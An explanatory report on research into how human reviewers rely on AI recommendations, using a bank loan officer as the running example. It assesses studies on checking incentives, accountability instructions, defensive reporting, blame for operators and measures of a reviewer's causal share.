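However large the penalty for errors, the accuracy at which the officer should accept the system's recommendations without checking never rises above her own, which is 95 per cent. If the system is right 97 times in 100, then under the formula she should accept every recommendation, even if the bank would dismiss her for a single mistake. Good credit systems may well be more accurate than the people who review them, and in those cases fear of a bad outcome gives an officer no reason to check.

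A penalty for not checking works differently. Holstein and colleagues do not model one, but their algebra also applies to it. Suppose the head of credit inspects one file in ten and penalises the officer 50 points if she signed without reading it, whether or not the loan was sound. Skipping the check now loses her 5 points on average, equal to the effort it saves, so the accuracy above which she would skip it returns to 95 per cent. If he inspects two files in ten, that threshold rises to 120 per cent, so she would read the file however accurate the system was. This gives an economic reason to judge reviewers on process, but the penalty works only if he can tell which files she read.

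The bank would want the officer to read files even when the system is more accurate than she is on average, because she may catch some of its mistakes. The model omits this benefit because it assumes she must choose between the AI's answer and her own, whereas a real reviewer can compare the two. An officer who is usually less accurate than the system can still notice that £2,600 and £4,000 don't match.

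Some shortcuts can make sense for the bank because the officer's time costs money. For a small overdraft, it could be sensible to accept a slightly less accurate answer to save ten minutes. Holstein and colleagues allow for this in low-stakes work. Shortcuts are a bigger problem when the officer does all the checking but bears only a small part of the loss. The bank could lose most of the £20,000 it lent to the café owner, while the officer might lose a fraction of her bonus.

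### An experiment with bonuses for independent work

If the effort of checking makes people accept too much AI advice, an employer could pay them for that effort. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus to their model for correct answers that people work out themselves. In the example above, the officer would earn the bonus 95 per cent of the time, so a bonus of about 5.3 points would offset the effort of checking. The bar for accepting the AI's advice would then return to 95 per cent.

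The researchers tested the idea on 180 people recruited through Prolific. Each had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's label and confidence level. Participants could accept that label or choose their own on another screen, which didn't show the AI's label. The researchers selected the photographs so that people usually did better than the AI on a third, the AI did better on another third, and the two did about equally well on the rest.

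The three groups of 60 could each earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed £1, but in different ways.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a right answer of one's own | None | 3p | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was low |
| Share of AI labels accepted directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
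| Average number of photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label, but accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant. But with only 60 people in each group, gaps of about one percentage point would normally be well within the range of chance, and the significance seems to depend on how the researchers weighted the participants.

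The targeted bonus looks better on the photographs where people usually beat the AI. Accuracy there rose from about 50 to 57 per cent, an improvement a bank would want. Holstein and colleagues believe the bonus directed effort to where it was most useful, since accuracy rose significantly only on photographs that carried a bonus. But the gains were 1.3 percentage points on those photographs and 1.0 on the others, too close together to support that explanation. People offered the targeted bonus also reported more mental strain and worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages suggests they gave about 15.4 right answers in their five minutes, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus.

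Some participants collected the bonus without doing the work, by declining the AI's label and then entering the same label themselves on the next screen. The rate of such matching answers was 45 per cent in the fixed-bonus group, compared with 17 per cent with no bonus. Some of these people may have looked at the photograph and agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. A bank that rewarded officers for writing their own reasons could likewise get reasons that repeat the AI's recommendation in different words.

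The bonus in the emissions experiment had no clear effect, but Holstein and colleagues paid for each correct independent answer, and their task needed no special knowledge. Their results suggest that pay can change whether people try to answer for themselves, at least over five minutes and for a few pence per answer. Their experiment offered rewards but did not threaten blame, so it did not test how an officer who fears for her job would behave. Holstein and colleagues also expect such bonuses to be harder to use where staff have fixed salaries or results take a long time to appear, and both are common in lending.

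Another weakness of the targeted bonus for a bank is that it relies on the AI to indicate when it might be wrong. A system that treated the café owner's stated income as accurate could have recommended approval with high confidence, and the officer would then have earned nothing extra for opening the owner's bank statements.

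## Does telling people they are responsible change their reliance?

Telling people they are responsible for a decision does not reliably make them check automated advice more carefully. Students in a flight simulator made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. A similar instruction made no significant difference to professional pilots. Students who read that they were legally responsible for an AI-assisted hiring decision did not check the AI's ratings significantly more than other students. In several studies, people who felt accountable did check more, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

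### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid, and made some of them accountable before they began. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) reports that students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid's advice more and made fewer automation errors.

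This experiment is the best evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias, because the researchers assigned accountability instead of asking people how accountable they felt. What the students had to answer for also matters, since a student who let one of the aid's mistakes through would have had a worse result to explain.

Wilkins points out that in similar earlier experiments the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed close by. The researcher was presumably there for both groups, so this cannot explain the difference between them. But it may have made the students take the instruction more seriously than a loan officer would, because she seldom has anyone nearby who is about to ask how she decided.

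The experiment may also have understated the effect of accountability. Skitka and her colleagues found it hard to create a group that felt unaccountable, because students in a laboratory expect someone to evaluate them. If the comparison group already felt watched, accountability might make a bigger difference to people who work unobserved.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two parallel experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to verify it and made significantly fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among people who felt accountable for their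 accuracy or performance.

These comparisons grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. When the researchers grouped them by the instruction they had received, accountability made no significant difference to performance. The link between feeling accountable and checking appeared only in a further analysis after the experiment.

That link could exist even if accountability had no effect. A conscientious pilot is likely both to check his instruments and to say he feels accountable for the flight. If the pilots described their feelings after flying, the checking itself may also have made them feel accountable. Comparing groups that received different instructions avoids both problems, and that comparison showed no clear benefit.

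The instruction may have made the pilots feel more accountable without changing how they flew. Or it may not have changed how they felt, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable for everything on board. Either way, the result gives a bank little reason to expect much from a sentence about responsibility in its code of conduct. But an experiment can miss a modest effect, so the result does not prove that accountability is useless to professionals.

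When the pilots explained their decisions, some also remembered cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. This is a problem for any firm that plans to ask staff for explanations weeks later. The officer who approved the café owner's loan might sincerely tell the head of credit that the bank statements had looked fine.

### Expecting an interview

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task. Some had a decision aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, and others had one that was right 60 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

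If the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13, so the result needs repeating. But it does suggest that accountability may help most when the automated advice is poor. A credit system accurate enough overall for a bank to use could still be wrong four times in ten for a small group, such as sole traders with irregular incomes.

Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. Forty students at Arizona State University each played a 16-minute computer game in which they ran one hospital while an automated agent ran another. They scored a point for each patient they treated and could lend the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons. The agent lent staff back in roughly the same way.

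Half the students read on a training slide that they would be "interviewed by a subject-matter expert" and would have to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped the computer from collecting data. To make this believable, Wilkins left an unplugged hard drive beside the computer.

| Average result | Expected an interview | Thought nobody was recording |
|---|---|---|
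| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Student's own score | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Agent's score | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Combined score | 137.55 | 135.8 |
| Felt prepared to justify decisions (out of 7) | 5.55 | 5.95 |

The students who expected an interview lent more staff and treated fewer patients themselves, while the agent treated more. The combined score rose by less than two points, which was not statistically significant. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that accountable students took longer to make decisions.

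A single line on a slide made the students more generous towards an automated agent, even with no boss present. The agent gave no advice that could be wrong, so the game could not measure whether anyone caught an error. The students may have lent more staff because they thought an interviewer would approve of cooperation. A loan officer who wanted to look cooperative might follow the scoring system more often.

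The difference in accountability between the groups was also unusually large. Bank staff already know that their computers record what they do, so introducing interviews makes them only a little more accountable. In Wilkins's study, one group of students expected an expert interview and the other apparently had no accountability. Even so, those who expected the interview did not report working harder. They rated their effort at 3.1 on a scale up to 7, compared with 3.4 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

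### A hiring dashboard with planted errors

The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues comes closest to what a firm does when it reminds staff of their duties. They recruited 100 people, mostly through a student mailing list, flyers and social media, and excluded three who had technical problems and four who finished unusually fast. The remaining 93 had an average age of 23. Ninety per cent were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and ten people had some experience in human resources.

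Each participant played a recruiter and filled two jobs, first the head of a marketing department and then the manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard showed half the participants one overall percentage for each applicant, and showed the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The format of the ratings made no difference to how well participants chose.

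The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". To spot these errors, participants had to click through from the opening screen to an applicant's profile, which led to more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality. A third level held the transcript of a chat in which a chatbot asked the applicant about their personality.

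All participants read a printed explanation of how the dashboard worked. One group of 28 read nothing else. A second group of 32 also read that the dashboard only supported the decision, that European data protection law entitled applicants not to face a purely automated decision, and that participants therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessments. Their text also included the sentence "You are responsible for the selection decision" and a notice that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The researchers did not ask any such questions, and told them so at the end.

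The 33 people in the third group read that an algorithm had calculated the ratings, that similar systems had made errors in earlier studies, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding.

The software recorded every click, every page visited and the time participants spent on each level. The table shows the main results. "Detail pages" are the pages behind an applicant's profile.

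| | Basic information | Told they were responsible | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible (out of 5) | 2.64 | 3.50 | 2.70 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| Own rating of decision quality (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.16 | 4.26 |

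The responsibility text made people feel more responsible, but it did not significantly increase any measure of checking. In both tasks, people who read it spent slightly less time on the applicants' profiles than the group given only basic information (207 seconds against 234 in the first task). They also did not choose better applicants, averaging 4.18 right choices out of five over the two tasks, compared with 4.28 for the basic-information group.

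The rise in felt responsibility may partly reflect how it was measured. Participants rated how far they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because data protection law made them feel responsible. Only one group had just read about that law, so its members had an obvious reason to agree. The statement also combined checking with responsibility, so people who agreed were claiming to have checked for that reason, yet the software recorded hardly more checking in their group than in the others. A bank that surveyed its staff after an accountability campaign could get similarly inflated ratings.

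### What 93 people can and cannot show

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that an instruction has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Kupfer and colleagues calculated that they needed 90 people to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. But the relevant test compares only the 32 people who read the responsibility text with the 28 who did not. By a standard calculation, a comparison of that size has about a one-in-three chance of detecting such an effect.

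In the first task, the responsible group opened about two more detail pages than the comparison group, which opened about eight. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, ran from 3.9 fewer pages to 8.2 more. The reminder could therefore have cut checking almost in half or doubled it. The experiment does not support the claim that reminders work, but it cannot rule out a useful effect either.

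The accuracy results were also limited by a ceiling effect. Every group already chose more than four of the five right applicants, so even perfect checking could have added less than one. Kupfer and colleagues accept that the task was rather easy. A benefit from accountability might be easier to detect in a bank, where an officer may have dozens of files to check and the contradictory evidence may be hard to find.

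The ceiling cannot explain the results on checking, however, since participants could have opened more pages. People who opened more detail pages also tended to choose better (the correlation was 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second). These are also only correlations, and more careful people may both open more pages and choose better. Still, they make it hard to argue that the responsible group skipped the pages because they were useless.

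Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found no effect. First, the text may have made participants feel answerable for the outcome, which tends to help less than feeling answerable for the process. This explanation fits only partly, because participants also read that they would be asked about their reasoning. Second, participants in all groups may have expected the researchers to evaluate them and so already felt somewhat responsible, as Skitka's students had.

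The text also did not specify who would ask the questions, so participants may have expected a form at the end of the session rather than questions from an expert with the applicants' files open. The text may have changed how they saw their role without giving them reason to fear a difficult question.

Ordering people to check has had little effect elsewhere. In the second study of her NASA report, Skitka told some of the 144 students that they could verify the flight aid's instructions and others that they had to. Those who had to verify followed an average of 3.31 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had a choice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

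### Why the warning about errors did more

The participants whom Kupfer and colleagues warned about errors opened nearly twice as many detail pages in the first task as those with basic information, and this difference was significant. In the second task they opened more again, but the significant differences were in the chatbot transcripts. They spent 32 seconds reading them, compared with 15 for the group with basic information, and opened 2.3 of them compared with 1.2. (The published table also gives them far less time on the profiles in the first task, 121 seconds against 234. This may be a misprint, since the researchers describe the group as tending to check more on every measure.)

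Unlike a reminder of responsibility, a warning informs the reader that the advice may be wrong. A participant who thinks the dashboard is accurate can feel fully responsible and still see no reason to open another page. In the economic model of checking from the previous section, a warning lowers the reviewer's estimate of the AI's accuracy, which can make checking worthwhile even if the penalty for a mistake stays the same.

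The warned group still did not choose significantly better applicants. One likely reason is the ceiling effect. Another is that participants spent some of their extra effort reading more chatbot transcripts, which was unlikely to expose the planted errors because participants could find those only in the applicants' profiles. The warning told people to check "all relevant information" without saying which information was relevant.

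It did make them more satisfied with their decisions. They rated their own decision quality at 4.26, significantly above the 3.72 of the group with basic information. The responsible group's rating of 4.16 was also higher than 3.72, though that difference could be chance. A firm that judged either message by how confident its staff felt afterwards would see an improvement that did not appear in their choices.

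### Staff who check AI-written messages

The most recent test concerns generative AI in customer service. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six online experiments with a total of 1,370 people. Participants imagined having a job, read the facts of a case and reviewed text that an AI had supposedly written. Depending on the experiment, they decided whether to accept it, said how willing they were to oversee the AI, or both.

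Half the participants read that they were responsible for verifying the AI's work thoroughly and had to submit it to their manager and justify their decisions. The other half read that they needed to do only basic checks and that no manager would review the result. Le and Kunz then asked everyone how accountable they felt. The table shows the average answers in each experiment.

| Imagined job | What the AI got wrong | High accountability | Low accountability |
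|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing agency employee | Posts gave a shop the wrong opening hours and free-delivery offer | 6.07 | 5.63 |
| Retail customer analyst | A summary said reviewers liked colours that they had not mentioned | 6.03 | 4.87 |
| Marketing coordinator for a car dealer | An email extended an online-only deal to the showroom | 6.32 | 3.56 |
| Electronics shop assistant | A refund report left out a missing charger | 5.63 | 4.75 |
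| Clinic coordinator | A schedule ignored the doctor's break | 6.04 | 3.66 |
| Warranty claims handler | A letter blamed the customer's power supply for a possible defect | 5.96 | 5.14 |

Participants had to compare a fluent draft with a short list of facts, as bank staff do when they check AI-written text. The 160 people who played the analyst worked in retail, more than a quarter of them for over ten years.

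Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main cause of what they call AI complacency, the tendency to knowingly skip checking AI output. People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and in the first three experiments, those with higher scores were more likely to accept the wrong output. Among the retail workers, neither years of experience nor readiness to use AI made a significant difference to complacency.

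The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Although Le and Kunz assigned the instructions, their main analyses appear to use how accountable people said they felt, as the further analysis of the pilots did. Conscientious participants may have both felt more accountable and been less complacent. In the first three experiments, feeling accountable had no significant direct link to accepting wrong output after accounting for complacency. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on an indirect link, in which people who feel more accountable are less complacent and so accept less wrong output.

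Even if that chain is entirely causal, the instruction may have achieved little. In the first experiment it raised felt accountability by only 0.44 points. By the published estimates, that would reduce the odds of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours by about 7 per cent, which would lower an acceptance rate of 42 per cent to about 40. In the car-dealer experiment the instruction raised felt accountability by 2.76 points, and the same calculation would lower an acceptance rate of 47 per cent to about 40, a worthwhile reduction. But in the retail experiment, felt accountability explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in complacency, which is little for a main cause.

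The choice of comparison group also favours the accountability instruction, because people in the low-accountability groups read that basic verification was enough, instead of just receiving no reminder. If they checked less, they may have been following that guidance. In that case, a bank would learn only that it should not tell staff a quick check is enough.

The link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complicated and participants imagined having several other urgent jobs. It almost vanished when the workload was heavy but the task was simple. In the clinic experiment, complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI if their work was closely tied to a team's, but not if they worked alone. Le and Kunz suggest that people in a team assume a colleague will catch the mistake. Participants only read about the workload and the team, so these experiments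 may show only how people think such conditions would affect them.

### A reminder or a real audience

Much of the disagreement between these studies could come from whether participants believed someone would question them. The students in Wilkins's experiment expected an expert to question them, and they changed their behaviour. Participants who used the hiring dashboard read a legal text and a vague statement that they would be questioned, and their checking did not clearly change. The students in the 2000 flight experiment had to answer for their performance to researchers nearby.

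This comparison is suggestive at best because the experiments used different tasks and people, and the pilots do not fit it neatly. But it is consistent with Lerner and Tetlock's emphasis on a well-informed audience. A better test would give everyone the same hiring dashboard, show some people only the sentence about responsibility, and introduce others to the expert who would go through the files with them.

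If what matters is whether staff expect to explain their decisions to someone, most of what banks now do should have only a weak effect. Banks use codes of conduct, annual attestations and banners above the "approve" button to remind loan officers that they are responsible. These reminders don't lead an officer to expect that the head of credit will read a café owner's bank statements and ask her about them.

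### Judging the process or the result

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people should be accountable for outcomes or for their decision process. In the 2000 flight experiment, accountability for accuracy and for overall performance, which are both closer to outcome than to process accountability, reduced errors. Le and Kunz also cite work by Haduong and Smith in which higher stakes for performance led people to scrutinise AI recommendations more closely and decide more accurately. However, the earlier laboratory research that Patil and colleagues reviewed mostly favoured process accountability.

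In Le and Kunz's warranty experiment, some participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its claim review procedure, whatever the outcome. Others read that it would judge the results, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests. Participants who scored higher on complacency were also more prone to commission errors when they were judged on procedure, but not when they were judged on results.

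Complacency and errors no longer went together under outcome accountability, but this does not show that outcome accountability reduced errors. Being judged on results had no significant effect of its own on how prone people were to commission errors. The process condition was also narrow. Participants had to follow a set procedure, which Patil and colleagues feared would lead staff to complete the steps without thinking. Having to explain to a manager why the AI's letter was right would have been a different kind of process accountability.

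How soon a mistake comes to light may explain more of the disagreement. In a flight simulator, the gauge shows within seconds whether the aid was right, so a student held accountable for accuracy knows that checking it will reveal an error. In the warranty case, the diagnostic report already contained the fact that contradicted the letter. Loan outcomes take much longer to appear, so a bank that wants to copy the flight experiment could judge a loan officer on whether her decision matched the evidence available when she made it.

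### Novices and professionals

Students showed the clearest benefit, while the pilots showed no significant benefit. Professionals may have less to gain from a reminder because they have already learned from their work that they are answerable. In Le and Kunz's experiments, people often reported feeling quite accountable even in the low-accountability groups, where retail workers averaged 4.87.

If so, a reminder might help a trainee or temporary worker more than an experienced underwriter. But a novice may not know what to look for, whereas the pilots knew exactly which instruments to check. An accountability message would be most useful to someone who knows how to check but doesn't yet feel obliged to, and it is unclear how many credit officers fit that description.

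The retail workers are the only other working group in these experiments, and they took part online in an imagined job, where they could not lose a bonus or be called in by a manager. Kupfer and colleagues think instructions might have a stronger effect in real workplaces, because they expect staff there to be busier than the students in their laboratory. That is possible, since unhurried students may have checked fairly well without them. But an officer who has two minutes for each file has no time to check more carefully, even if the instructions make them feel more responsible.

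### One session or months of routine

These experiments were all short. Kupfer's participants worked for at most 20 minutes and Wilkins's for 16, and most of Le and Kunz's participants reviewed only one piece of AI output. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, and that they might need frequent renewal.

A written reminder is likely to lose its effect over time. A loan officer reads it with some attention on the first day, but by the two-hundredth sound recommendation she probably no longer notices it. Kupfer's participants discovered only at the end of the session that nobody would ask them to explain their choices. If nobody asked a loan officer to explain hers, she would realize this within a few months, and the reminder would then lose whatever force it had.

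A loan officer who has had to explain in a review why she accepted an income figure that the bank statements contradicted may check the statements for a long time afterwards. She may also become so anxious that she refuses sound loans. A bank could test this by randomly assigning lending teams to receive a reminder of their responsibility, have a sample of their files reviewed every week, or carry on as before. After six months, it could compare how many wrong AI recommendations each group caught and how many good ones it rejected.

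## When does personal accountability make decisions worse?

Personal accountability can make decisions worse when staff worry more about defending a decision than about getting it right. They may then choose whatever seems easiest to defend, which can mean following the AI, overriding it or passing the case to someone else. The clearest example in finance is when staff report suspected money laundering, because fear of prosecution encourages them to file weak reports. Accountability also does harm when it falls on a reviewer who could not have caught the error, because the bank may discipline her without fixing the cause.

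### Choosing the advice that is easier to defend

Accountable staff might reject good advice from an AI because they would struggle to explain why they trusted a machine. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested how people use advice when they expect someone to question the result. They asked 410 people on Amazon's online task marketplace to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photographs, basic details and the prices of similar houses. Half were deciding whether to sell, while the rest would put the figure on a small business loan application, where a lender might examine it.

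Everyone then received a second estimate, which was always 6 per cent below their own, and could revise their figure. For half the participants it came from an estate agent, and for the other half from an algorithm. Some also read that 90 per cent of the adviser's estimates fell within $5,000 of the sale price. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

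The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. A participant whose first estimate was $300,000 received advice of $282,000, so a weight of 0.72 meant a final estimate of about $287,000.

| Adviser | Deciding whether to sell | Applying for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, no accuracy rate | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm, 90% accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, no accuracy rate | about 0.57 | 0.58 |
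| Estate agent, 90% accurate | about 0.67 | 0.79 |

(The two approximate figures follow by subtraction from the published averages.)

People who were not given an accuracy rate for the algorithm relied on it more when they expected scrutiny. Caution about the price alone does not explain this, since people gave the estate agent's equally low figure about the same weight whether or not they expected scrutiny. Aghazadeh and colleagues, who had not predicted this result, suggest that people under scrutiny want to look objective and think of algorithms as less biased than humans. A loan officer with the same instinct might follow the scoring system to avoid accusations of favouritism, even if the file gave her a reason to doubt it.

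The effect of disclosing the accuracy rate partly supports the worry about rejected advice. Among the loan applicants, disclosure raised the weight given to the estate agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but did not raise the weight given to the algorithm's. Aghazadeh and colleagues think people who expect to be questioned concentrate on the one estimate in ten that the algorithm gets wrong, and more easily forgive a human with the same record. The weight given to the algorithm's advice also had less room to rise, because it started at 0.72.

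The experiment did not compare participants' final estimates with true prices, so it cannot show whether accountability made the estimates worse. The difference in accountability was also small. Loan applicants rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for people thinking of selling.

Research on auditors fits the original worry better. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that studies of financial reporting generally find that people give less weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, especially when inspectors are likely to examine the work. They also cite an experiment by Commerford and colleagues in which auditors, after hearing second-hand about specialists' errors, discounted evidence from an AI more than evidence from a human.

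These results are compatible if accountable people prefer whichever source they expect their audience to respect. A homeowner may think a lender will respect an algorithm, while an auditor may dread having to explain one to an inspector. A bank therefore can't predict whether accountability will make staff rely on AI too much or too little until it knows which decisions its managers question.

### Reporting everyone to be safe

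British bank staff who suspect money laundering must report it, and they can face criminal charges personally if they don't. They face no such charge for reporting an innocent customer in good faith, so reporting is the safer choice for them when they are in doubt.

A 2019 review of these suspicious activity reports by the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, found that the threat of individual criminal liability "encourages defensive reporting", according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission rejects lawyers' plea to narrow AML reporting*. The number of reports had doubled in a decade to a record 470,000 in 2018–19. Mondaq's *UK money laundering and the future of SARs* adds that 15 per cent of the reports the commission sampled did not meet the legal test of suspicion. If the sample was typical, about 70,000 reports a year failed it. Banks submitted about 83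 per cent of all reports, according to Mondaq's *Reform of the SARs regime*. PoliticsHome's *New guidance needed to improve anti-money laundering regime* explains that low-quality reports waste their writers' time and make it harder for the authorities to investigate real crime.

Nobody knows how many of these reports were made out of fear. The commission also blamed unclear definitions and a law that covers the proceeds of any crime, however minor. Most of the reports it sampled met the test, and failing to report one trafficker may do more harm than reporting several innocent customers. WilmerHale's *W.I.R.E Debates* (2019) notes that the commission recognised the effect of personal liability but declined to recommend replacing it with an offence for firms.

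An AI that screens transactions could strengthen the habit of defensive reporting. Suppose it raises 200 alerts, of which ten involve real crime. If an analyst dismissed one of the ten, the bank's records would show that the system had flagged it. She can avoid blame for dismissing an alert by forwarding all 200, but then she has not separated the ten from the other 190, which is the job the bank employs her to do. Fear of blame would then make her over-rely on the alerts without helping her notice the crimes that the system misses.

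In lending, the same fear could have the opposite effect, because bad approvals eventually come to light and wrong refusals usually don't. A frightened loan officer might turn away sound borrowers whom the AI had recommended. Or she might approve everyone it recommended, because she could point to the recommendation if anything went wrong.

### How others judge an override

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether following advice protects people from punishment. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice encouraging one of the two options, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4.

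A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish the person who had made it, and every point they spent took three from that person. The table shows the average number of points they spent.

| Choice | No advice | Followed the advice | Went against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all the points | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
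| Gave some to charity | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

People who went against advice received more punishment than people who followed it, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Even people who ignored selfish advice and gave to charity were punished slightly more than those who followed it. A loan officer could reasonably fear that managers will judge her the same way. That fear would give her less reason to work out her own answer, as the earlier example with unequal penalties showed.

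However, the experiment tested punishment for selfishness, not for mistakes. Someone who reads advice to give to charity and keeps the money anyway seems to have made a deliberate choice, whereas an officer who wrongly overrides the AI has usually misjudged a file. Following advice also gave only partial protection from blame. When evaluators divided responsibility between the adviser and the person who chose, they still put most of it on the person who chose. They assigned slightly less to the adviser when it was an AI.

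Managers may also give too little weight to how good the system is when they judge staff. In Douer and Meyer's (2022) *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, people worked in pairs, and one did a task using an automated aid while the other watched. The observers gave too little weight to the aid's abilities when they judged how much the other person had contributed to the result. Douer and Meyer warn that managers could make the same mistake and blame staff who were right to trust the system.

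### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage, and argued that people can take the moral and legal blame when such a system fails. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen by accident or by design.

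Suppose a scoring system recommends several bad loans. If the bank disciplines the officers who signed them, it can tell its regulator that it has dealt with the problem and leave the system unchanged. The officers who replace them will see the same faulty recommendations.

Experiments give this idea some support. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people mainly blamed the driver for a crash, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid it. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, is more reassuring. Across its three studies, 628 people read short stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, and they blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. On this evidence, a reviewer who did what she was supposed to should escape most of the blame.

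A bank decides what its officers are supposed to do. If its policy requires a thorough review of every file but its targets make that impossible, an officer breaks the policy every day, and anyone who judges her by it will find her at fault. Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A bank that can point to a careless officer may therefore face fewer questions about its AI.

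### Measuring the reviewer's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with an automated system. They separate the duties that come with her role from her causal responsibility, meaning her actual influence on the results. For a reviewer who has the final say, the formula is:

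Causal share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

X is her decision and Y is the system's recommendation. H(X), the entropy of her decisions, measures how hard they are to predict, and H(X | Y) measures how hard they are to predict once the recommendation is known. If she always follows the recommendation, H(X | Y) is zero and so is her share. If her decisions are unrelated to the recommendations, her share is 100 per cent.

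For example, suppose a system recommends approving 80 of 100 applications and refusing the other 20, and a reviewer follows 98 per cent of each kind of recommendation. H(X) is then about 0.745 and H(X | Y) about 0.141, so her share is 19 per cent. This is much higher than her 2 per cent override rate because entropy gives rare outcomes more weight than their frequency alone would.

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share that a reviewer would have if she made the best use of the system. This share depends mainly on how well she and the system can each tell good cases from bad ones. In their main example, her share falls below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as good at this as she is, even though she can still overrule it.

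*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared this ideal with the behaviour of 60 students who played factory quality inspectors. The students saw rectangles of different lengths and decided which ones represented defective items. The researchers made defective and sound items hard to tell apart for half the students and easier for the rest. Every student worked with a weak system, which classified about 69 per cent of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified about 87 per cent correctly.

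| Student's task | System | Ideal share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the strong system kept far more influence than they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the system every time. The researchers did not ask them to justify their decisions, so accountability did not cause the problem, but it could make it worse. Douer and Meyer expect that people who can add little to an advanced system may lose motivation or interfere more than necessary, and an officer told that every decision is hers has an obvious reason to interfere.

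The measure does not show whether a person's influence is good. A reviewer who decided every case by tossing a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. A person with a small share may also still be to blame. The officer who signed the café owner's loan had little influence on the result because she didn't read bank statements she could have read. To judge her fairly, the bank must consider what she could have contributed as well as what she did.

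### A junior reviewer with two minutes

Now suppose the bank gives the café owner's file to a junior reviewer who has two minutes for each case. Her screen shows his application form and the AI's recommendation, but she can't open his bank statements or credit report. She needs a manager's permission to override the recommendation.

However responsible the reviewer feels, she cannot discover that the café owner earns £2,600 a month instead of £4,000. Douer and Meyer argue that people contribute significantly only when they have something the system lacks, such as an independent source of information or better judgement. This reviewer has neither. If she follows every recommendation, her causal share is zero. She could raise it by asking to refuse a few applicants so that she looks diligent, but the decisions would probably get worse.

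Douer and Meyer describe her position as a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which someone has a duty without the authority to carry it out. More authority would not be enough, because she would still lack the facts to use it well.

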